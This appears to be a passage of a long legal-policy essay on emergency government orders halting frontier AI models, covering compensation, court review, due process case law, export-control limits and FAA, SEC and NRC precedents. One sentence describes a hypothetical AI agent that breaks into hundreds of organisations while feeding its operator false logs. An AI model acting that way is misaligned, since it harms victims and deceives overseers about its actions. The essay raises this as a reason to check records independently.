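A company that defeats an unlawful order in court usually gets the order cancelled but recovers none of its lost revenue. The main statute for challenging federal agencies doesn't provide damages. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but courts often refuse payment when the government only restricts a business in an emergency. During the Second World War, officials closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for more urgent mining. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme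 Court held that the government owed the owners nothing.

Suing the official personally is not much better. After the NRA won at the Supreme Court, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because earlier cases had not clearly established that her alleged conduct was unlawful.

Congress could create a right to compensation, but paying for every needless halt would discourage justified ones. In the earlier example, one positive test justified a halt of about nine days, even though 85% of such halts would be unnecessary. At $137 million a day, compensation for each unnecessary halt would cost about $1.2 billion, several times what the Commerce Department's export-control bureau spends in a year. Officials who expected to pay that much might wait for more evidence while a dangerous model kept running.

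Compensation should depend on what officials knew and not only on whether the model proved harmless. Under a fair rule, the government might pay nothing for the first few days of a reasonable mistake, then pay in full from the moment when a second test or other new evidence should have led officials to lift the order. If a court found retaliation, the government would owe the company for every day the order was in force.

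The threat of payment would probably affect how long a halt lasted more than whether it began. The threat would be weaker if the money came from the Treasury's general fund for court judgments, because the officials responsible would lose nothing. Congress could require the department to report each payment publicly and name the official who signed the order. Congress would also have to decide whether customers could claim payment, because a small company that had built its product on the halted model might go bankrupt before the developer's profits fell noticeably.

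## Court review before or after an order

A company can collect compensation only after a court finds an order unlawful, which may take months. A law that allows halt orders must therefore also specify when a judge first sees the evidence, who must bring the case, and whether the model keeps running in the meantime.

### Who waits while the court decides

Congress could require the agency to win a court order before any halt takes effect. Anthropic's October draft bill would work this way, and California is seeking a court order under ordinary law in its case against OpenAI. Private groups can also seek one. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes a lawsuit by four nonprofits that want a court to freeze frontier AI development because of the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophes.

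If a judge must approve an order before it takes effect, the model keeps running until the judge rules, and the public is exposed to harm in the meantime if the model is dangerous. At the speed of the July attack on Hugging Face, waiting an hour for a judge would allow nearly 300 more actions, and waiting a day would allow about 7,000.

Alternatively, officials could halt the model at once with a provisional order that lapses on a fixed date unless a court upholds it. This is one of the options in Anthropic's June framework. American surveillance law works similarly. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent without a warrant, but must tell a judge immediately and apply for approval within seven days. If the judge refuses, the wiretap ends. For an AI model, a delay in the court's ruling would harm the company until the deadline and put the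 public at risk afterwards, because the order would lapse and the model could run again.

The remaining design lets officials act first and leaves the company to sue afterward. The June letter worked this way, and the AI Kill Switch Act would too. The halt harms the company and its customers for as long as the case lasts. Anthropic waited 17 days for temporary relief in its California case against the Pentagon. A company that earns $137 million a day from one model would lose about $2.3 billion if the model were halted for 17 days, compared with $274 million if the order lapsed after two days.

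| Design | Who must go to court | If the court has not ruled | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order first | The agency | The model keeps running | The public, if the model is dangerous |
| Provisional order | The agency, by a deadline | The order lapses | The company until the deadline, then the public |
| Company must sue | The company | The order stays in force | The company and its customers, if the model is harmless |

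If an order stays in force until the company wins, the agency gains from every postponement. An order that lapses by default gives the agency a reason to hand over its evidence quickly and ask for an early hearing. The provisional order is therefore the best of these designs for a real emergency. However, an official could let an order lapse and issue a nearly identical one the next morning, so the law should require new evidence for a second order. It should also let the judge, but not the agency, extend the deadline once by a few days in case a hearing overruns.

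California hasn't decided whether courts would review a shutdown order before or after it is issued. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would require companies to have verified ways to shut down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but the announcement doesn't mention court review. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom also plans an executive order to help state agencies put new AI rules into effect faster. If the legislature doesn't specify the courts' role, companies will probably have to sue to get an order reviewed.

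### The constitutional rule on acting first

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's or company's property without due process of law, which usually means a hearing beforehand. The main case on exceptions concerned a man named George Eldridge, whose disability benefits officials stopped in 1972 because they believed he had recovered. He argued that they owed him a full hearing before the payments ended. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Supreme Court that judges should weigh three factors:

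- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards

Eldridge lost, even though a claimant in his position could wait more than a year for a final decision. The Court thought a hearing would add little because these cases usually depended on written reports from doctors. Officials also had to let claimants see the evidence and reply in writing before payments stopped, and anyone who eventually won received all the missed payments.

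Anthropic had much less protection in June than Eldridge had. The letter contained no details for it to answer, and no law entitled it to compensation for lost revenue if the order proved unjustified. The ruling against Eldridge therefore supports a halt without a prior hearing less strongly than it first appears to.

Later cases deal with how soon a hearing must follow. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of John Barchi, a New York harness-racing trainer whose horse tested positive for a drug after a race. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but racing officials suspended him for 15 days.

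The Court held that New York officials could suspend the trainer before a hearing. A test result from the state's expert gave them probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe he was at fault, even though nobody had yet cross-examined the expert. But New York set no deadline for the later hearing and gave officials another 30 days to decide after it, so a trainer could easily serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court found this unconstitutional and said the hearing must begin and end "without appreciable delay".

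Nine years later, in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a much longer wait, of up to 90 days, was not too long in principle. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, had suspended the president of a small Iowa bank without a hearing after a grand jury charged him with lying to the agency. By law, he could get a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days after that.

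The justices considered how much the delay would hurt Mallen, why the government needed the time and, perhaps most importantly, how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. A grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause that Mallen had committed a felony, whereas no independent body had examined the case against Barchi.

When Congress passed the banking law in 1966, a suspended banker had no right to a hearing at any time. A court ruled against that version in 1976, and Congress added the hearing and its deadlines two years later. An AI law without a prompt hearing might also need a court ruling and an amendment to fix it, and a company would be offline in the meantime.

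*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to a halt order because it involved closing a business. Federal inspectors could shut a coal mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public. The Supreme Court upheld the power, partly because the rules described the danger specifically enough to guide inspectors and because a mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

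### Applying the factors to an AI model

The company's private interest in a halt case is large, and much of the harm is permanent because some customers won't return. Customers have a weaker claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off the home's funding, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A customer like Legion LegalTech would face the same objection.

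If officials act on one test, the risk of error is high because most positive results may be false alarms. A hearing before the order would do little to reduce that risk, but one held several days later, after the company had repeated the test, would be far more useful.

The government's interest in stopping a cyberattack or a weapon is at least as strong as its interest in keeping horse racing honest. But cost is a weak reason to skip the later hearing, because officials might issue only a few halt orders in a decade, while the disability system handles enormous numbers of claims.

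A court applying these factors would probably let officials act before a hearing if they had specific evidence of an urgent danger, but require one within days. The June order looks more like Barchi's suspension than the banker's. The order lasted eighteen days, no independent body had approved it, and the company had no date for a hearing.

Commerce could respond that Anthropic had no property right in its foreign sales, in which case due process might not protect them. Since *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court has held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Commerce could add that the letter never prohibited serving American customers and that Anthropic chose to cut them off. That argument is weak in practice because the company could not separate its American and foreign users in time, but it could still make a due-process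 claim much harder to win than it would be under the three factors alone.

A law that openly ordered a company to shut down a model would avoid most of that dispute. The FRONTIER Act would probably satisfy the Constitution, since it promises a fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable because the company would have no right to see the evidence, and so could hardly answer it. The Secretary, rather than a judge, would reconsider the order within five days. That may be acceptable, because due process doesn't always require a judge at this stage, as the banker's hearing before the FDIC shows.

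Congress can also require more than the Constitution does. Ninety days may have been tolerable for a bank president under indictment, but a company losing $137 million a day would lose about $12.3 billion in that time.

### How quickly a judge can rule

American courts can already issue temporary restraining orders in urgent cases. Such an order requires someone to do something, or stop doing it, until the judge can hold a proper hearing. An agency could seek one against a company that refused to halt a model, and a company could seek one against an agency that had halted its model.

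A federal judge can issue such an order after hearing only one side. The applicant must give sworn, specific facts showing that serious and irreversible harm would happen before the other side could be heard. It must also describe its efforts to notify the other side or explain why it should not have to. An order issued this way lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once, for the same period. The other side can ask the judge to cancel it on two days' notice, or sooner if the judge allows.

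Courts can realistically rule within one or two days, even in a large dispute. On 5 January 2026, the Trump administration froze more than $10 billion in childcare and family assistance for five states. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report 2026* (2026) reports that the state sued on 8 January and obtained a restraining order the next day. A longer-lasting injunction followed in February.

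In July, a federal judge took two days to reject a request from Elon Musk's xAI to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused because the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. A company that negotiates with the government for weeks after a halt order could face the same criticism if it then asks a court for urgent relief. A delay of a few days would be easier to excuse, since a halt order comes without warning.

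A court can rule within an hour if the question is simple and a judge is already on call. Many federal courts keep a duty judge for emergencies outside office hours. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013) that judges in one Kansas county had approved search warrants by email in under 15 minutes. But judges handle similar requests from police all the time, and few have ever seen a report on a jailbreak.

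A judge could check within an hour that the order named the right model, that an identifiable person had tested it, and that the official had considered milder measures. The judge could not settle a technical dispute in that time, but wouldn't need to, because a short halt requires much weaker evidence than a long one. Congress could therefore require a quick check before the order, with only the government heard, and a full hearing a few days later. If no judge answered within the hour, officials could issue a provisional order.

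Congress should also name one court to hear these cases. Anthropic had to challenge the Pentagon's designation in two courts, which disagreed. A company that can choose its court will also look for a sympathetic one. A single court could keep a duty judge, a secure room and a list of technical experts ready.

### Evidence the company cannot see

Officials may have learned of a danger from a spy or an intercepted message. Judges can read classified evidence in private, without the company or its lawyers present. This protects the source, but nobody is there to challenge the evidence.

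In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit limited how much evidence officials can withhold from a company. A Chinese-owned company had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, the judges held that the company could still bring a due-process claim, and that officials should have shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The ruling came nearly two years after the order, so it is more useful as a rule for officials to follow than as a remedy for a halted company.

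Britain goes further by using special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue against it on the excluded party's behalf. After seeing the evidence, they usually can't discuss it with that party, so they might overlook a mistake that an engineer would notice at once. In a halt case, the court could also admit a few of the company's own security-cleared engineers. Companies that work for defence agencies probably employ some.

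Much of the important evidence wouldn't need to be kept secret from the company. A report on how a model behaves concerns the company's own product, and its engineers are often best able to check it. Officials could disclose the technique while hiding who sent the report, unless the technique would identify the sender.

### Deference and technical knowledge

Judges give officials a lot of leeway on national security. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and gave substantial weight to the government's view of the danger. The D.C. Circuit showed similar deference when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials also cited national security for the June order, so a judge reviewing it might have hesitated to overrule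 them.

But this leeway has limits. In October 2025, Judge John Bates ruled on Commerce's refusal to release records about why it had restricted exports to a Chinese chipmaker. WorldECR (2025) reports that he found it was not enough for the department to assert that releasing classified information would cause damage. The chipmaker's lawyers had first requested the records two years earlier. The case concerned access to records, not the restriction itself, but it is still an example of a judge asking Commerce to explain itself.

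A court has more reason to defer to an agency's prediction, such as whether a hostile government would use a certain model in an attack, than to its finding on a fact that engineers can check, such as whether a rival model gives the same answer to the same prompt. Congress could direct the court to decide such facts independently and put the burden of proof on the agency. If the law instead allowed a halt whenever "the Secretary determines" that a danger exists, a judge might ask only whether the Secretary had made the determination.

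Judges also lack technical training, and this objection has some force when they have days instead of months to decide. Federal judges can already appoint their own experts. For halt cases, the court would need to choose them in advance, because many people who understand frontier models work for a developer or own shares in one. The expert could tell the judge whether a test was sound, which questions to ask, and how long it would take to reproduce a disputed result.

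An adviser would also know not to rely on a single set of records. Colgan and colleagues imagine an AI agent that breaks into hundreds of organisations while giving its operator false logs. The operator could honestly swear to a judge that nothing was wrong. Records from the cloud provider or the victims would help check those logs.

Congress could go further and create a specialist panel. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal usually hears cases with a legally qualified chair and two other members, who may be economists or accountants. A similar panel for AI could include an engineer, but a federal judge would probably have to make the final decision or be able to review it.

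The American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance shows the benefits and risks of specialisation. Its judges routinely handle secret evidence and can call on outside lawyers and technical experts. From 1979 to 2012, however, the court approved more than 33,000 applications and rejected only 11. The rejection count understates the judges' scrutiny, because the government often changes an application after they question it. Still, judges who nearly always hear from the government alone may come to share its outlook. Even if a halt court approves the first order without hearing from the company, it should hear the company in person within days.

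### Why export-control orders are so hard to challenge

All of this assumes a court has the power to examine the order properly. Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act lets a judge cancel a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence or gave an explanation that doesn't fit the facts.

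The Export Control Reform Act removes that route. With two narrow exceptions, it exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on public comment, agency hearings and judicial review. The Freedom of Information Act still applies, so the Chinese chipmaker's lawyers could at least sue for records. An earlier export statute, from 1979, had a similar exemption. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that it was the only major statute of its kind to shield the Commerce Department in this way.

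Companies can still go to court, but with weaker arguments. Earlier rulings collected in Midpage's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) establish that losing ordinary review doesn't necessarily end all review. A company may argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond their legal powers. An *ultra vires* claim succeeds only if the company shows a plain violation of the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

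FedEx went to court to object to being liable for carrying restricted goods when it did not know what was in the packages. It had to prove that Commerce had patently misread the law, and the court dismissed its claim. FedEx might have done better under the ordinary "arbitrary and capricious" test, according to *Contrary to National Security*, an article in a Columbia University law journal.

In July 2020, Commerce put a Chinese subsidiary of the clothing manufacturer Esquel on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, over alleged forced labour. Esquel disputed the finding and complained that it had received no notice and no chance to submit evidence. Two years after the listing, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend it. Esquel had also claimed a violation of due process but didn't rely on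 that claim when it asked for the suspension, so the court did not decide whether a constitutional challenge would succeed.

If Anthropic had sued in June, it would have had to show that the statute clearly ruled out treating remote use as an export, not just that Commerce was probably wrong to do so. BIS's earlier opinions on cloud software would have helped, but an agency can change its position, and the 2018 Act doesn't mention AI models. The company's best claim might have been that the lack of notice and a hearing was unconstitutional, as in *Ralls*.

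By contrast, courts can review orders made under the emergency sanctions law, IEEPA. In a 2010 case about export restrictions that Commerce was then enforcing under IEEPA, the D.C. Circuit noted that the Administrative Procedure Act provides for judicial review because IEEPA doesn't mention it. If Commerce had based the June restrictions on IEEPA, Anthropic could have asked a court for ordinary review. When officials have a choice of statutes, their choice can therefore determine how closely a judge examines their reasons.

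Four days before the June letter, Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had criticised Executive Order 14409 on similar grounds, arguing that the order relied on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass judicial accountability. Congress could correct the worst of the problem without creating a new halt power by making any export-control letter that restricts an AI model subject to ordinary judicial review, while leaving Commerce's other export decisions exempt.

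### Review that no company has to request

Better access to the courts would not help a developer that is afraid to sue. A developer depends on the government as a customer, a regulator and a source of export licences, so it may reasonably decide that winning a lawsuit would do it more harm than giving in. Anthropic did not sue over the June order.

Automatic review avoids this problem because the agency has to file the case. When police arrest someone without a warrant, for example, a judge must generally decide within 48 hours whether they had probable cause, as the Supreme Court held in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991). The suspect doesn't have to request this, and weekends count towards the deadline. A halt law could require the agency to send its evidence to the court when it issues the order. Congress could also set a deadline for the ruling, as it does for some appeals against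 emergency orders in aviation.

A company that wanted to please the government might decline to argue against the order. The judge could appoint an independent lawyer to oppose it, and could also invite customers to describe the harm to them. Customers could matter a lot, since one customer, Legion, was willing to sue when Anthropic was not.

If the government expected to lose, it could also lift the order just before the ruling. Federal courts can decide only live disputes, but they make an exception for disputes that end before courts can fully review them and are likely to affect the same party again. An eighteen-day order is easily short enough. Legion would have more trouble showing that Commerce was likely to cut it off again.

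The judge should also examine any deal that ends a halt. The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a federal court to decide whether the settlement of a government civil antitrust suit is in the public interest before approving it. A similar rule for halt orders would require officials to file every promise a company made to get its model back and explain how each related to the danger. A judge who reviewed Anthropic's commitments in June might have accepted the new classifier at once and asked why the company also had to supply computing power.

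## Rapid halt orders in aviation, securities and nuclear power

Three American regulators can already issue halt orders that take effect before they are reviewed, and have done so for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a pilot or a type of aircraft, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can stop trading in a company's shares, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can suspend a licence to handle radioactive material. Their procedures differ mainly in how soon someone outside the agency reviews the order and what happens if no one does.

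### Grounding a pilot or an airline

Pilots, mechanics, airlines and aircraft manufacturers all need certificates from the FAA. Under 49 U.S.C. § 44709, the FAA Administrator can suspend or revoke a certificate after finding that air safety and the public interest require it. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency. An appeal normally puts the order on hold, but the order takes effect immediately if the Administrator tells the board there is an emergency. In that case, the FAA must still tell the holder its reasons, but it need not give the holder the usual chance to reply first.

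The holder has 48 hours from receiving the order to ask the board to review whether there is an emergency. The board must rule on that within five days of the request and decide the whole appeal within 60 days of the filing. According to NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, holders have ten days to appeal, and the hearing must finish within 30 days. Under these deadlines, Anthropic could have had an independent ruling on the emergency by 19 June, a week after Commerce's letter and eleven days before the order ended.

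A single judge rules on the emergency without a hearing. The losing side cannot appeal that ruling because a second layer of review would hardly fit into five days, as the NTSB explained in *Practice and procedures*. Under the board's rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the judge assumes the FAA's factual allegations are true and asks whether putting the order on hold would probably compromise safety. The judge can also consider written evidence about whether there is an emergency.

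This is a good check on an official who calls an old paperwork violation an emergency, but a weaker one on an official who is wrong about the facts. In the June case, a judge who assumed that Amazon's jailbreak was as serious as the government said would probably have left the order in force.

Congress added the five-day review in 2000. Before then, a pilot who thought the FAA had invented an emergency had to wait up to 60 days for the final decision. Pilots' groups campaigned for what they called the Hoover Bill, after the air-show pilot Bob Hoover. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, accepted in its *Issue Brief* that the FAA needed the emergency power but complained that the agency was using it far more often than before. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* describes a case in which the FAA used the power to revoke a pilot's certificate about a year and a half after the alleged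 violations.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA uses a different section of the U.S. Code, titled *Regulations and orders*, to ground every aircraft of one type. The Administrator must be "of the opinion" that an air-safety emergency requires immediate action. The order can take effect without notice, but the FAA must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. The NTSB does not review the order. Anyone with a substantial interest in it has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review, and the court has no deadline for ruling.

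The FAA used this power against Boeing's 737 MAX on 13 March 2019. Crashes of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March had killed 189 and 157 people. The FAA at first said it had no data showing the jets were unsafe. It changed its position hours after Canada joined some 40 other countries in barring the plane (Miller and Gillies, 2019, *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes*). The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites wreckage and refined satellite data that had come in that day and suggested the two crashes might have a shared cause.

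The law gives the FAA Administrator the power to ground aircraft, but President Trump announced the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*). Boeing said it had itself recommended the grounding, according to Business Jet Traveler. The grounding was very unlikely to be a pretext, because 346 people had died and most of the world's regulators had acted before the FAA. But the Administrator works for the president, who could presumably announce an unjustified grounding in the same way.

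The FAA was wrong to wait for evidence linking the crashes, because two crashes of a new aircraft in less than five months were already a strong reason for a short grounding. Foreign regulators made up for some of the delay because each could close its own airspace to the aircraft without US approval, but they could do much less about an AI model running on American servers.

The order was also better drafted than the June letter to Anthropic. The FAA published it within five days, with numbered findings and the name of an official to call. The order let planes already in the air finish their flights, and it let the FAA permit flights without passengers for repairs and testing. An AI order could similarly let a hospital finish moving its patients' cases to another system and let the developer's engineers keep working to fix the flaw.

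But the grounding had no end date. It was to last until the FAA found that the emergency no longer required it, which took 20 months, a long time for an emergency measure. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) describes how the agency replaced the general ban with a directive listing what airlines had to fix on each plane before flying it again. Pilots also had to complete new training. The emergency could end because engineers could identify the faults, correct them and test the result.

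### Ten days without trading

The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The commissioners need only believe that the public interest and the protection of investors require it. They do not have to prove fraud (Hamilton & Associates Law Group, 2026). A company can ask the SEC to lift a suspension or go to a federal appeals court, but the suspension usually lapses before a court can rule.

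The SEC can also suspend trading across the whole market for up to 90 calendar days, but under *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934*, the suspension takes effect only if the president notifies the SEC that he does not disapprove. Congress did not require a second decision-maker for an order against one company, where favouritism is a bigger risk.

In February 2018, the SEC suspended trading in three penny stocks, Cherubim Interests, PDX Partners and Victura Construction. Baker McKenzie's *U.S. SEC Halts Trading in 3 Penny Stocks Tied to Cryptocurrency* (2018) reports that the companies claimed to have acquired AAA-rated assets from a subsidiary of a cryptocurrency investor. The suspension gave investors time to find out what the claims were based on.

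In the 1970s, the SEC could suspend trading in a stock for up to ten calendar days, and it got around this limit by issuing a new order whenever the old one ran out. The U.S. Supreme Court case *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) concerned suspensions of Canadian Javelin, a company whose press releases the SEC considered misleading. The SEC suspended trading in its shares from November 1973 to January 1975. It did so again that April, after Canadian police began investigating manipulation of the stock, and issued 37 consecutive orders over the following year. Samuel Sloan, a trader who owned 13 shares, sued and argued the case himself.

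All nine justices ruled for him. Justice William Rehnquist called summary suspension "an awesome power with a potentially devastating impact", and held that the SEC could not use it for more than ten days on a single set of circumstances. The SEC was supposed to use those ten days to prepare slower remedies, such as an injunction, that give the company a hearing. The SEC objected that those remedies take time and evidence. Rehnquist replied that agencies often make this complaint about procedures that let the other side answer, and that the SEC had sought an injunction against Canadian Javelin while suspending its shares.

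The ruling came two years after the last order had expired and more than four years after the first. It left open whether the SEC could issue a second suspension for a new emergency, which would be a serious gap in a law on AI. Fresh evidence of stock manipulation is fairly rare, but people find new ways around a popular model's safeguards all the time. An official who wanted to keep a model offline could probably cite a new jailbreak every ten days. A ban on renewals would need to specify that another example of the same weakness does not count as a new emergency.

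A ten-business-day limit would hardly have shortened the June order either. If the count began on the Monday after Commerce's letter and skipped Juneteenth, the order would have expired on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the controls.

A short order can also do permanent damage. Few companies resume normal trading after a suspension, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC Trading Suspensions Under the Securities Exchange Act*. Some of them were probably frauds with no legitimate business, but even an honest company would find it hard to convince investors that it was honest after a regulator had suspended trading in its shares.

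The SEC's broad standard also allows new uses. The law firm's 2026 article argues that the SEC could suspend trading in companies the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, without any new law or rule. Those links may well matter to investors, but such suspensions would use a power meant to protect investors for foreign policy, much as Commerce used export controls to take a chatbot offline.

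### Suspending a nuclear licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and the use of radioactive material under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Its regulation on emergency orders, eCFR's *Orders*, requires an order to describe the violation or hazard. The order can take effect immediately if the NRC finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful, even if nobody is in danger.

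The licensee has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing. It can also ask the agency's administrative judges to cancel the order's immediate effect, on the ground that the NRC acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. The licensee must produce evidence first, but NRC (2015) clarified that the agency's staff then have to persuade the judges. The staff have five days to respond to the request. The judges must rule "expeditiously" but have no fixed deadline, and they cannot pause the order in the meantime. A ruling for the licensee takes effect only when the commissioners who run the agency allow it.

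Review of an immediately effective order can be slow. On 10 December 2004, the NRC suspended two licences held by Safety Light, a Pennsylvania company that made illuminated exit signs, after it fell behind on payments into a fund for cleaning up its contaminated site. In NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2005), issued on 24 January, 45 days after the suspension, the judges refused to cancel its immediate effect. Missed payments are a good reason to act against a licensee, but the danger they pose does not grow within hours.

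The NRC's rules favour the agency far more than the FAA's do. That is easier to defend when an error could release radiation over a city, because wrongly restoring a licence may do hundreds of times as much harm as needlessly suspending one. People who expect an AI catastrophe will prefer the NRC's rules. Those rules would be a poor fit for a case like Fable's, where the known flaw was modest and the ruling would have come almost four weeks after the order ended.

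Congress took a different approach to railways. Under 49 USC 20104, an emergency safety order lapses if someone requests a review and the government does not finish it within 30 days, unless the Secretary of Transportation finds in writing that the emergency continues. This gives the government some reason to finish on time, though it can keep the order in force by writing another finding.

| Order | Finding required | Who decides | First review outside the office that issued it | How it ends |
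|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, one certificate holder | An air-safety emergency | Administrator | NTSB judge, within 5 days of a request made within 48 hours | NTSB decision within 60 days of the appeal |
| FAA, all aircraft of a type | Administrator's opinion that there is an emergency | Administrator | Federal appeals court, with no deadline | When the FAA lifts it |
| SEC, one stock | SEC's opinion that the public interest and investors require it | Commissioners | Federal appeals court, usually too late | After 10 business days at most |
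| NRC, one licensee | A need to protect health, safety or the public interest, or a wilful violation | The NRC or its staff | NRC's own judges, with no fixed deadline | When the NRC lifts it or a hearing settles the case |

### How often the orders were wrong

The best figures are for the FAA. *Aviation Safety* (1998), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined 3,742 emergency orders, mostly against pilots and mechanics, in cases that closed between fiscal years 1990 and 1997. The FAA eventually dropped 170 of these cases and 52 ended in a reversal, together about 6%. Another 620 ended in other ways, mostly because the certificate expired or the holder passed a new examination. If all of those people had been fit to fly or work from the start, the share of needless orders would rise to about 23%. Both shares are far below the 85% share of false alarms in the earlier example of a single positive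 test.

The FAA achieved this by taking its time. Half of its emergency orders came more than 132 days after it learned of the violation, and only 4% came within ten days. Officials told the auditors that they were reluctant to revoke a certificate without clear and convincing evidence, and that many cases did not look like emergencies until inspectors had investigated them. This caution is reasonable, but an agency that investigates for four months should seldom be wrong, so its record is not much of a guide to how often officials would be wrong about an AI model they had to judge in an afternoon.

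The power also grew without any change in the law. In 1990, the FAA decided that it should generally revoke a certificate at once if the holder had shown a lack of qualifications, instead of waiting for the appeal. Emergency revocations rose from 184 that year to between 264 and 382 a year afterwards. The change is defensible, because an unqualified pilot can otherwise keep flying for months. But it brought the meaning of "emergency" closer to "serious", and an agency with the power to halt AI would be tempted to broaden the term in the same way.

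Treatment varied by region as well. The FAA's Western-Pacific office issued 197 emergency orders against medical certificates, which pilots need in order to fly, while the Southern office issued 33 despite having the most general-aviation pilots. Officials were unsure why. One lawyer suggested that her office was efficient and that others might let such certificates expire. A pilot's outcome could therefore depend on which office handled the case, even if no official bore the pilot any ill will.

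The SEC's record was worse. In a separate opinion in Sloan's case, Justice William Brennan wrote that the agency had kept one security suspended for 13 years. Its public notices contained almost nothing but boilerplate. When the SEC finally offered Sloan a chance to object, it required him to state under oath why its undisclosed conclusions were wrong, which Brennan called "obscurantism run riot". He feared the limit on renewals would mean little unless the SEC had to give reasons each time.

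None of this measures retaliation. If an inspector pursued a pilot he hated and the pilot really had falsified a logbook, the auditors would have counted the case as a success.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Amodei's comparison between AI and aviation depends on regulators being able to define a safe product. The FAA has detailed standards for how an aircraft must be built and maintained, and when it grounded the 737 MAX, it could eventually specify the required repairs. No equivalent standards exist for frontier models. Commerce accepted Anthropic's new classifier in June, but no published standard specified how well it had to work. Without one, an official can keep finding reasons to extend an order, and a developer has trouble proving that it has done what safety requires.

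Models are also harder to inspect than aircraft. Investigators compared the flight paths of the two 737s and examined the wreckage, but engineers can read every number in a model's weights and still not know what the model will do in a situation they haven't tried. Models are easier to test, though, because every copy is identical. Testers can run the same suspicious request thousands of times without endangering anyone, and compare the results with those from rival models, all within the same day. A short deadline for a second opinion is therefore more realistic for AI than for aircraft, provided a test can settle the dispute.

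The agencies' records come from regulating many small firms and individuals. In 1996 the US had 622,261 pilots and 3,057 air carriers and air taxis, so auditors could compare thousands of orders and notice that practice differed between regions. With a handful of frontier developers, there would be perhaps a few orders in a decade, too few to show such a pattern. Officials would also have few earlier cases to follow, and judges would have few precedents to hold them to.

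The most powerful companies barely appear in these records. An earlier report, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991), counted 52 emergency revocations against air taxi and commuter operators over about four years, five of which were later overturned or reduced. No major airline received one in that period. The SEC told the Supreme Court in Sloan's case that it seldom suspended stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how an agency would treat a company as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can afford better lawyers than an air taxi firm but is also far more likely to have displeased the president. The grounding of the 737 MAX is the nearest precedent, but it is only one case, and by the end nobody disputed the danger.

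The regulators in these three fields also have more expertise than Commerce has in AI. The SEC dates from 1934, the FAA from 1958 and the NRC from 1975, and the NRC keeps inspectors permanently at working reactors. Commerce's AI testing centre dates from 2023. An inexperienced agency is more likely to mistake an impressive demonstration for a serious danger, and more likely to need the developer's help to tell the difference. Experience will not fully solve these problems. After six decades of regulating aircraft, the FAA still relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and it was among the last regulators to ground the plane.

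## Time limits and approval by the legislature

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to make sure that emergencies end. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, yet the oldest one still in force dates from 1979. An expiry date alone may therefore do little to keep a halt order short. Under laws in Britain, France and South Africa, a measure ends unless legislators vote to keep it.

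### How a one-year limit stopped working

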